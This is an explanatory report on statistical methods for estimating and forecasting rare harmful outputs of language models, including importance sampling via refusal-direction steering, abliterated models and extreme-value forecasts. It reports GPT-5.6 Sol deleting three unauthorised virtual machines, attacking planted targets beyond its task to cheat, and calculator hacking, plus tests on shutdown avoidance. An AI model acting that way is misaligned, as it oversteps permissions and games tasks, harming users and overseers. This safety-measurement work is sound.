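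The GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026 gives forecasts instead of measurements. Before release, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and graded the results. It predicted 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers, a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and a fall in bad answers on mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI singled out the last two changes as statistically significant, but it used a 10% threshold and did not correct for testing several categories. If it tested ten categories, about one would appear significant by chance even if no rates had changed.

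These forecasts can't be compared with the GPT-5.4 figures to judge whether the models improved, because OpenAI substantially changed its simulation method in between. A direct comparison would suggest that harassment fell from 63.4 to 8.6 per 100,000 and that bad mental health answers rose from 5.2 to about 20. OpenAI warns that even its own figures for GPT-5.5 are not comparable with its earlier estimates. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable because OpenAI simulated both models in the same way.

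The card also shows that failure rates can be much higher on hard tests than in ordinary use. On conversations that OpenAI selected because earlier models had handled them badly, GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content 5.2% of the time, over 70 times the rate forecast for real traffic. Both figures can be accurate, because the test used difficult prompts, while real traffic also includes all the prompts on which the model almost never fails.

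Most of the published rates are between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, far higher than the average of 1 in 10 million in the mixed-prompt example. They mainly concern moderately bad and fairly common violations, because the samples are too small to measure rarer ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur about 12,500 times a day. Williams and colleagues discuss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one. Estimating risks that rare requires extrapolation or methods that deliberately make failures more common.

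### Unlucky draws and systematic faults

When a harmful answer comes to light, the obvious check is to run the same prompt again, because a systematic fault will usually repeat itself and an unlucky draw usually won't. With D(c) and H(c) again standing for a prompt's share of traffic and its harm probability, the chance that a rerun of a randomly chosen harmful case is also harmful is

Σ D(c) H(c)² / Σ D(c) H(c)

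This is because prompt c produces harmful cases in proportion to D(c) × H(c), and a rerun of that prompt is harmful with probability H(c). In the mixed-prompt example, about 1 in 1,000 of these reruns is harmful.

The rerun has to recreate the original conditions, including the earlier conversation and any tools the model was using. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to predict that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live service. A developer who saw a few cases and tried to reproduce them in that simulation could easily have dismissed them as bad luck.

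One of the better-documented failures of an individual agent happened inside OpenAI. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. When the agent couldn't find them where it looked, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

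Although OpenAI describes such behaviour as rare, other evidence in the card suggests that the incident reflects a systematic tendency that appears in unusual situations, not bad luck alone. In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed a rise of similar size. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is part of the cause, and found that instructions stressing persistence could make the problem worse. In a separate test that planted a user's changes where the agent might overwrite them, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to protect them 17% of the time. The missing names were probably the rare part of the incident, and once the agent encountered that situation, the chance of a harmful action may have been quite high.

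The evidence is clearer for the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking tasks, were central to the incident. OpenAI afterwards built a test from the hardest of these problems and planted a second target in the surrounding systems, outside the assigned task, that a model could attack in order to cheat. At its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4% of the time. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives a similar figure of 48% for how often GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target.

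The model made such attacks in 55.4% of runs, so they could be expected under these conditions, and a few dozen runs of the right test would have revealed this. The test was deliberately extreme and did not rerun the incident itself, so the rate doesn't measure how often such attacks would happen in normal use. GPT-6 Astra made no such attacks, which suggests that training can largely remove the tendency, at least in the situations tested.

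Failures in conversations about suicide often have a systematic element too. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can break down in long conversations, and that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked because they rated it as less serious than it was. The prompt includes everything said so far, so the same question can be much more likely to get a harmful answer after 200 messages than at the start. Asking the question 10,000 times in new chats would give a precise estimate of the probability at the start, but would not detect the increase.

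## How can a rare answer to one prompt be measured?

The simplest way to measure a prompt's harm probability H is plain sampling. The tester draws n answers, counts the k harmful ones, and estimates H as k/n. The prompt can include a long earlier conversation, provided it is the same for every draw. The estimate is correct on average, but when harm is rare, a precise estimate requires a very large number of draws.

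### Plain sampling

The typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of H, is

relative error = √[(1 − H) / (nH)] ≈ 1 / √(nH)

Estimating H with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 harmful answers. Since n draws produce nH harmful answers on average, this requires about a million draws if H is 1 in 10,000, and 100 million if H is 1 in a million.

Showing only that H is below some limit takes fewer draws. If all n draws are harmless, the 95% upper bound on H is about 3/n. A tester therefore needs about three million draws, all harmless, to show that H is below 1 in a million.

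A model can fail this test even if its H is well below the limit. If H were 1 in 10 million, three million draws would have a 26% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. After one harmful answer, the tester would need about 4.7 million draws in total, with no second harmful answer, to establish the same limit.

The full Clopper–Pearson interval covers any number of harmful answers and has a lower end as well as an upper one. For a 95% interval, the two ends satisfy

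P(k or more harmful answers, if H = lower end) = 0.025

P(k or fewer harmful answers, if H = upper end) = 0.025

For example, 10 harmful answers in 10,000 draws give an estimate of 1 in 1,000 and a 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.8 in 1,000. With no harmful answers in n draws, the interval runs from zero to about 3.7/n. The upper end is higher than 3/n because the interval divides its 5% chance of error between the two ends.

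### Drawing from a more harmful model

Importance sampling reduces the number of draws by taking them from a proposal model in which harm is common, then correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of answer x under the target model, whose harm probability we want to know, and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

H = Σₓ p(x) h(x) = Σₓ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

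The right-hand side is an average over answers from the proposal, where each harmful answer counts as its weight, p(x)/q(x), and each harmless answer counts as zero. To estimate it, the tester draws n answers from the proposal, adds up the weights of the harmful ones, and divides by n. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

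Suppose H is 1 in 10,000 and the proposal answers harmfully 20% of the time. If the proposal makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, that factor is 2,000, and each harmful answer has a weight of 1/2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. In 500 draws the tester expects 100 harmful answers, which give an estimate of 100 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ / 500 = 10⁻⁴. Only the count is uncertain, so the relative error is √(0.8/100), or about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million draws to be as precise, 2,500 times as many.

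The ideal proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal H, so a single draw would give H exactly. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its probabilities depend on H itself.

### Why the real gain is smaller

Real proposals make some harmful answers much more likely and others only slightly, so the weights vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error:

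(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the proposal's rate of harmful answers, and D measures how much the proposal's mix of harmful answers differs from the target's. In the example above, r was 0.2 and D was zero.

Suppose a medical question has two kinds of harmful answer, a false reassurance and a wrong dose, and each accounts for half of H. The proposal gives the false reassurance 19.9% of the time and the wrong dose 0.1% of the time. Its harm rate is still 20%, but a false reassurance has a weight of 0.00025 and a wrong dose a weight of 0.05. With 500 draws, the relative error rises from 9% to 71%, and the gain over plain sampling falls from 2,500-fold to 40-fold.

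There is also a 61% chance that the 500 draws contain no wrong doses. The estimate is then about half the true value, and the tester cannot detect the error from the sample because all the weights in it are equal.

Long answers reduce the gain further, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios p/q for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the ratios vary independently by about 10% from token to token, then after 400 tokens the weights typically vary by a factor of about 7 in either direction. In the 20% example, that alone would reduce the gain from 2,500 to roughly 37. If only 100 tokens varied, the gain would be about 800.

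Angell and colleagues designed their proposals with these problems in mind. They first steered the target model, changing its internal activations while it ran. They averaged the activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Removing part of the activations along this direction makes the model refuse less often, and they could choose how much to remove.

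Two further adjustments, mixing and switching, bring the proposal closer to the target. Mixing sets the proposal's probability for each token to a weighted average of the steered model's and the target's. If the target has a 10% weight, no token can have a ratio above 10, although the product over many tokens can still be large. In switching, the steered model writes only the first part of the answer and the target writes the rest, so the ratio for every later token is exactly 1. Switching should work well for models whose safety training mainly affects how answers begin, because the proposal then has to supply little more than a harmful opening.

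The researchers then chose the strength of the steering, the share of the target model, and the point at which to switch. They drew answers under random settings for 10% of the prompts and picked the combination that gave the harmful answers the highest probability, weighting each answer by how likely it was under the target. They used these settings for every prompt. Choosing the settings this way approximately minimises the KL divergence from the ideal proposal to the real one. This direction of the divergence is mass-covering, so it heavily penalises a proposal that neglects some of the target's harmful answers.

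Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws than plain sampling. Uneven weights are one reason this factor is so far below 2,500. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers but also a greater mismatch with the target. The selected settings gave the lowest error for every model tested.

The other reason is how they measured the gain. They compared 1,000 or 500 draws from the proposal with a reference run of 10,000 plain draws, so the largest gain they could have shown was 10 or 20. They also excluded prompts whose reference run contained no harmful answers, which has a 37% chance of happening when H is 1 in 10,000. The true gain may be larger for rarer harm. In their tests, importance sampling had a bigger advantage for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than for hallucination, which was more common.

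Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events and found larger gains. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the proposal by adjusting the target model's weights. Training uses a related quantity that changes smoothly, such as the probability of a delete command if the event is an agent destroying data, so it needs no examples of the event itself. A penalty keeps the proposal close to the target, and this penalty is strengthened during training when the importance weights become too uneven.

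The method was tested on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters. Each event was defined by the presence of particular tokens. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. But its estimates were still imprecise. With 128 draws per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. A useful training signal is also easier to find for a particular token than for bad advice that a model could word in countless ways.

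All these forms of importance sampling require the target model's probability for each sampled answer, and building the proposals requires access to that model's activations or weights. Outside researchers can meet these requirements with open models but usually not with commercial ones.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation does without weights. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, used a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, and an "abliterated" copy that lacks the refusal direction. At every token they combined the logits of the two:

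logits(α) = α × original logits + (1 − α) × abliterated logits

At α = 0 the model is the abliterated version, and at α = 1 it is the original. In the experiments, once the harm probability was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. The original model's harm probability could therefore be estimated by measuring harm at values of α where it is still common, fitting a line to the logarithms, and extending it to α = 1.

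Suppose that 100 answers at α = 0.5 include 30 harmful ones, and 100 answers at α = 0.6 include 3. The harm probability falls tenfold for each 0.1 increase in α, so extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of 3 in a million. If chance had produced 5 harmful answers at α = 0.6 instead of 3, the estimate would have been about 39 in a million, 13 times as high. The actual procedure is less sensitive to chance because it usually has more points to fit. It moves down from α = 0.95 in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 answers at each step, until at least half are harmful. It then moves back up with a larger sample at each step and stops when a sample contains no harmful answers.

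Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, for which 100 draws from the original model had produced no harmful answers. They measured how well each method separated requests that gave at least one harmful answer in 100,000 draws from those that gave none. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. Logit Path Extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer draws. The saving in computation is probably closer to 15 times, because every draw runs two models.

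AUROC measures how well a method ranks prompts. If every estimate were ten times too high, the score would be the same, so the result doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. The method also beat importance sampling, but only a basic version that drew every token from the abliterated model, without the mixing, switching, and selection that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

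The straight line was observed for one pair of models. If the true curve bends between the last measured point and α = 1, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many answers the tester samples. However, the method works with any pass/fail test, including an entire automated attack over several turns, because it doesn't require the probability of a particular answer.

### Editing one answer repeatedly

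Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, took a method from statistical physics that needs no second model. It forms a Markov chain, a sequence in which each answer depends only on the one before. At each step, the software cuts the current answer at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps either the new answer or the old one, depending on a score s(x) that is higher for more extreme answers. If all answers have the same length and the new ending comes from the model itself, the chance of accepting the new answer is

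min{1, exp(b × [s(new) − s(old)])}

where b sets how strongly the chain favours high scores. With b = 1, the chain always accepts an answer with a higher score, and accepts one that scores 2 points lower 14% of the time. In the long run it produces answers in proportion to p(x) exp(b s(x)). This has the same form as the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but here the "reward" can be for harm.

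To recover the original probabilities, the researchers ran the chain at many values of b and added some plain samples. Answers from neighbouring values of b overlap, and the researchers used these overlaps, with an established method from computational chemistry, to calculate how the samples at each value relate to the original distribution. The combined samples map the distribution from typical answers far into the tail.

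Dorman and colleagues tested TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They studied 100-token continuations of one opening and asked how often the text would be very hard to read, according to a standard readability formula. Plain sampling and the Markov chain each generated over 400 million tokens. For plain sampling, that produced about 4 million continuations, few or none of which were extremely hard to read. The Markov chain could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimates.

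Some of the tail estimates still changed by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the length of the chains, so they describe these estimates as probably the right order of magnitude. They also found that many of the extreme texts repeated one syllable dozens of times. The model assigned quite high probability to these texts, even though no such text would appear in children's stories.

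Readability varies smoothly, so the chain can move towards difficult text a little at a time. A judge that only labels answers "harmful" or "harmless" gives the chain no direction until it happens to find a harmful answer. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother score that tracks the behaviour of interest. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events whose probabilities they had checked independently, and it found no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the small edits, which make it hard to reach a different kind of answer. They were comparing the method with their own, but the explanation is plausible.

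The Markov chain needs only the text of the answers, so researchers could in principle use it on a commercial model through an API. The API would have to let them supply the beginning of an answer and ask the model to continue.

### Redirecting answers before they are finished

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many answers in parallel. At intervals, it copies the partial answers that seem likely to become harmful and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weights of the remaining answers so that the final estimate is still correct on average.

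In the made-up case of the two medicines, the harmful answer "Perfectly safe" begins with the token "Perfectly", which has a probability of 0.001. On average, one in 1,000 partial answers will begin with it. Replacing that partial answer with 500 copies, each with 1/500 of its weight, gives 500 chances to see how it ends instead of one. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 begins with "Perfectly", leaving nothing to copy.

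*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies the twisted version to language models. This version adds a learned function, called a twist, that scores partial answers by how likely they are to lead to a harmful answer. The software can also use the twist to draw tokens that lead there more often. The ideal twist is the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. After "Perfectly", this is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Before the first token, it is 0.0003, the prompt's overall probability of a harmful answer.

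Knowing the ideal twist would therefore require having already solved the problem, so in practice it has to be approximated. *Foresight* (2026) notes that any positive twist keeps the estimate unbiased. However, a bad twist makes the estimate vary more from run to run, which can be as damaging as bias when there is time for only one run. Yang and colleagues also point out that learning a twist for a yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, which are hard to get when it is rare.

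A way around this is to approach the event in stages. Suppose the judge gives a score s, and a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L_K ends at the score that counts as harmful. Then

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁)

If each stage keeps a tenth of the answers, six stages are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes the standard adaptive form of this method, which sets each threshold from the current scores, discards the answers below it, copies the rest, and alters the copies so that they differ. With 1,000 independent answers at each stage, the relative error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need about 18.5 million draws to match it. In practice the copies remain related, so the true error would be larger.

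*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, August 2026) combines a twist with stages of this kind. Any method with stages requires a graded score, because a judge that answers only yes or no provides no intermediate levels.

Two months later, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, most of the same group (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that draws every token from the target model, with no learned twist. At regular points, they sort the partial answers into groups and give each group about the same number of continuations, while keeping its total weight fixed. A small group of unusual answers therefore gets far more continuations than it would in proportion to its probability. They group the answers by the model's internal activations at first, when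 the judge's score is not yet very informative, and by that score later.

They compared this method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues. Each run of a method used 1,024 answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average of five runs for three categories of harmful request.

| Category | Plain sampling, 10,000 answers | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Importance sampling | Weighted Ensemble |
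|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Weighted Ensemble came closest to the reference each time, but measuring harm this common hardly requires a special method. At a harm probability of 2.59%, plain sampling with 1,024 answers would typically be off by only 19%. The two other methods also seem to have worked badly. In the disinformation case, only 2.34% of the answers from importance sampling were harmful, which is below the target model's own rate, even though a proposal is meant to make harm more common. The table is therefore weak evidence about how the methods would compare if all were well tuned.

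Liu and colleagues also tested a rarer event, toxic text from a small story-writing model. Their reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000 comes from about a million plain samples, of which only 13 were toxic. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that count runs from 0.66 to 2.1 in 100,000. The average estimates were 1.37 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, 1.67 for importance sampling, and 1.19 to 1.29 for the three best versions of Weighted Ensemble. All of these are inside the interval, so we can't tell from this test which method was most accurate. The researchers calculated that the best version of Weighted Ensemble was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and that a version relying on the judge's score alone was less than half as efficient.

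Weighted Ensemble with internal activations has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. The researchers reused samples from another story prompt but lowered the score at which text counted as toxic, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Weighted Ensemble with internal activations gave estimates between 28.5 and 29.5. The other two methods gave 11.3 and 12.1 because their samples were concentrated on text that met the stricter definition and included too little of the text that met only the looser one.

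### Adding up harmful answers in a tree

Every estimate so far could be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead compute a lower bound on H. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. When a search finds a partial answer that the judge classifies as harmful, it adds the probability of that partial answer to a running total and stops exploring the branch. The total can never exceed H, because the search counts each harmful branch only once and any it hasn't found would only increase the total.

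The search chooses where to look by scoring each partial answer on its probability and on how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful answers. If the scores are a poor guide, the search finds less harm and the bound is lower but still valid.

The bound assumes that once a partial answer is harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This is always true if the judge only looks for forbidden words, as it did in three of the experiments. It may be false if the judge reads the whole answer, because a model can begin a harmful answer and then correct itself. The search would then include the corrected answers in the probability of harm.

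In one experiment, researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. They allowed 1,000 generated tokens per setting. At each step, the model could choose only from the K most probable tokens. The last column shows the upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from plain sampling with the same number of tokens.

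| Temperature | Lower bound, K = 10 | Lower bound, K = 20 | Upper end from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9% |
| 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |

Plain sampling found no harmful answers at any temperature, so its lower bound was always zero. The tree search proves that harmful answers are possible, but their frequency remains very uncertain. At a temperature of 1, H could be anywhere from about 4 in 10 million to 5%, a more than 100,000-fold range. The upper end is so high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 70 complete answers, and the tree search does not lower it. To show that harm is rare, a tester would still need plain sampling or one of the estimates.

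The bounds are lowest at low temperatures, as expected, but they also depend on what the search found. For a request about robbing a bank, the bound at K = 10 was 1.3 in a million at a temperature of 0.4 and only 1.8 in 100 million at a temperature of 1. The search may have missed more of the harm at the higher temperature, so the smaller bound doesn't show that the model was safer there.

For Phi-4, the highest bound in a similar experiment was 3 in 100 trillion. The search found an odd token, "IAA", that was very unlikely but still among the ten most probable, and after it the model listed the ingredients. Plain sampling would almost never produce this token, so it would be a poor way to find the fault. The examples a tree search collects could be useful for further safety training even when the bound is tiny.

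The limit of K tokens, called top-K truncation, also affects what the bound means. The software keeps only the K most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If the top ten tokens have 80% of the probability, rescaling raises each of them by a factor of 1.25. If this happened at 20 tokens in a row, the answer would be 87 times as likely as under the full model. Truncation also gives a probability of zero to any answer that needs a token outside the top K.

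Nazeri and colleagues calculate their bounds from these rescaled probabilities, so a bound for K = 10 applies only to a service that uses K = 10 and the same temperature. It may be too high for the same model without truncation. A tester could get a lower bound for the full model by searching the same branches and multiplying the original probabilities, because the branches left out could only add to the total.

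## How can risk be forecast across untested prompts?

The methods so far measure the harm probability of a prompt the tester already has. A deployed model receives millions of prompts that nobody has tested, and the worst of them may be far riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much riskier by measuring how quickly the highest harm probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows.

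### Extending the tail with a straight line

Suppose a developer tests m prompts and expects to receive n similar prompts after release, where n is much larger than m. Let p be the harm probability of a randomly chosen prompt, and let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n reaches:

P(p ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

In a test of 1,000 prompts, about ten will reach Q(100), so the developer can estimate Q(100) directly from the results. There is only about a 1% chance that any will reach Q(100,000), so the developer has to extrapolate from the results to estimate it.

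To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each harm probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, 0.4 for 50%, and 4.6 for 99%. It has no upper or lower limit, so extending a trend in the scores can never produce a probability above 1.

The shape of the trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random draws approximately follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of prompts above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line:

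ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. By definition, one prompt in n exceeds the score that corresponds to Q(n). Putting ln(1/n), or −ln n, on the left and solving for the score gives

Q_ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The developer finds a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The formula Q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))) then converts the forecast score back into a probability. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

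Suppose that factor is one half and the worst of 100 prompts has a harm probability of one in a million. Then a ≈ −3.3 and b ≈ −13.3.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Harm probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 18% |

A developer who tested 100 prompts would have found none with more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, yet should expect one of the first 100,000 prompts from users to have about a one-in-six chance.

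The forecast is very sensitive to the slope of the line. Even if the tail is straight, fitting the line to ten points typically leaves an error of about 30% in how fast the score rises with ln n. In the example, an error of that size would change the forecast for 100,000 prompts to about 4% or about 40%, depending on the direction of the error.

The assumption of a Gumbel tail is also open to question. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with the scaling laws of training, in which a model's loss falls as a power of the computation spent on it. Picking the worst of n prompts is a crude form of optimisation, so −ln p might fall as a power of n in the same way. This analogy is a reason to try a power law, but it doesn't prove that the power law holds. The power law also implies that the harm probability gets close to 1 if n is large enough. If a safeguard kept the probability below 10%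 for every prompt, the forecast would eventually be far too high as n grew.

### Three quantities to forecast

The same line gives forecasts of three kinds of risk. The first, worst-prompt risk, is the highest harm probability among the n prompts, and its forecast is Q(n). This risk matters most when someone could find the worst prompt and reuse it.

Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose harm probability exceeds a threshold τ. To forecast it, the developer finds the number of prompts n′ at which Q(n′) = τ and takes 1/n′ as the share. In the example, the line reaches a harm probability of 50% at about 2 million prompts, so roughly one prompt in 2 million would get a harmful answer more often than not.

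The third is aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer across n prompts. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw n harm probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary prompts and the fitted line for prompts more extreme than one in m, and then use the usual formula to combine them.

If the line in the example held throughout, the average probability of harm would be about 1.5 in 100,000. About 90% of that would come from the worst 1 in 1,000 prompts, and a random sample of 100 prompts would probably include none of them.

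### Tests on Claude models

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts that tried to extract a particular piece of information. The researchers discarded prompts that already contained the key term and measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared its forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

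The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores rather than only the ten highest. The table shows each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-prompt risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
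| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-prompt risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The extreme-value method did better in every row. The gap is largest for behaviour frequency, because a moderate error in the height of the tail produces a much larger error in the number of prompts that cross a fixed threshold. Using more test prompts also helped the extreme-value method much more than the baseline, as expected if a larger test samples further into the tail.

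For misuse, 72% of the forecasts of worst-prompt risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer who makes one forecast can't tell whether it is within a factor of ten, and the method as published gives no margin of error.

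Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The extreme-value method underestimated worst-prompt risk 34% of the time, and the baseline 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method. However, even a perfect value of Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The extreme-value forecasts therefore clearly tend to overestimate the risk.

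### What stood in for harm

Most of these tests measured the probability of specific wording rather than the chance of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence for worst-prompt and aggregate risk. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of the key term in that sentence, given the words before it. This second probability is higher, but it applies when an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

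A smaller experiment measured something closer to real harm. The researchers drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts per setting, and counted the share containing the key term. They kept only the substances for which no prompt in an initial batch of 100 had a share above 50%. The forecasts of worst-prompt risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in the test was also the worst in deployment gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3. When the highest share was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

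These errors are much smaller than those for the fixed sentence, but the task was easier. The forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts, and the highest shares were already large, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. An answer can contain the key term without being useful to an attacker.

The tests on misaligned choices dealt with ordinary developers instead of attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants with varied personalities in fields such as sales, medicine and education. The researchers then gave the model 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For example, it had to choose whether to accept a temporary shutdown for an update. The researchers measured how the probability of the misaligned option varied with the system prompt.

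Forecasts of worst-prompt risk were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. Forecasts would be most useful where no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the misaligned option, but in those cases the average error rose to 14 points, against 18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined groups of ten questions into a single measure, the two methods had similar errors. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

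They also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a budget for finding dangerous prompts. A tester could have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a few prompts or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku write 10 to 100 times as many. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

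### How far the line can reach

The longest forecasts in these tests covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to the 2.5 billion that ChatGPT receives in a day would be a 2.5-million-fold extrapolation, more than twice as far on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to such deployments, but checking this directly would require running billions of prompts. In the budget experiment, they found that the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

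The method also requires the test prompts to come from the same source as the later ones. Past traffic may be a reasonable guide to ordinary use, but attackers change their prompts when they learn what works. If a new kind of jailbreak spreads, a line fitted to older prompts does not account for it. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the line during deployment, which would shorten the extrapolation and use more recent prompts.

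### New wordings of familiar requests

Angell and colleagues tested a simpler forecast, using the harm probabilities they had estimated by importance sampling for their 7,725 rewritten requests. They randomly assigned 30% of the rewrites to a test set and treated the rest as prompts that arrive after release. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

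1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 2% of the test prompts have a harm probability above 10%, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will also be above 10%. Angell and colleagues plotted these forecasts against the results for the remaining rewrites and found a good match at different thresholds, but they give no figure for the error.

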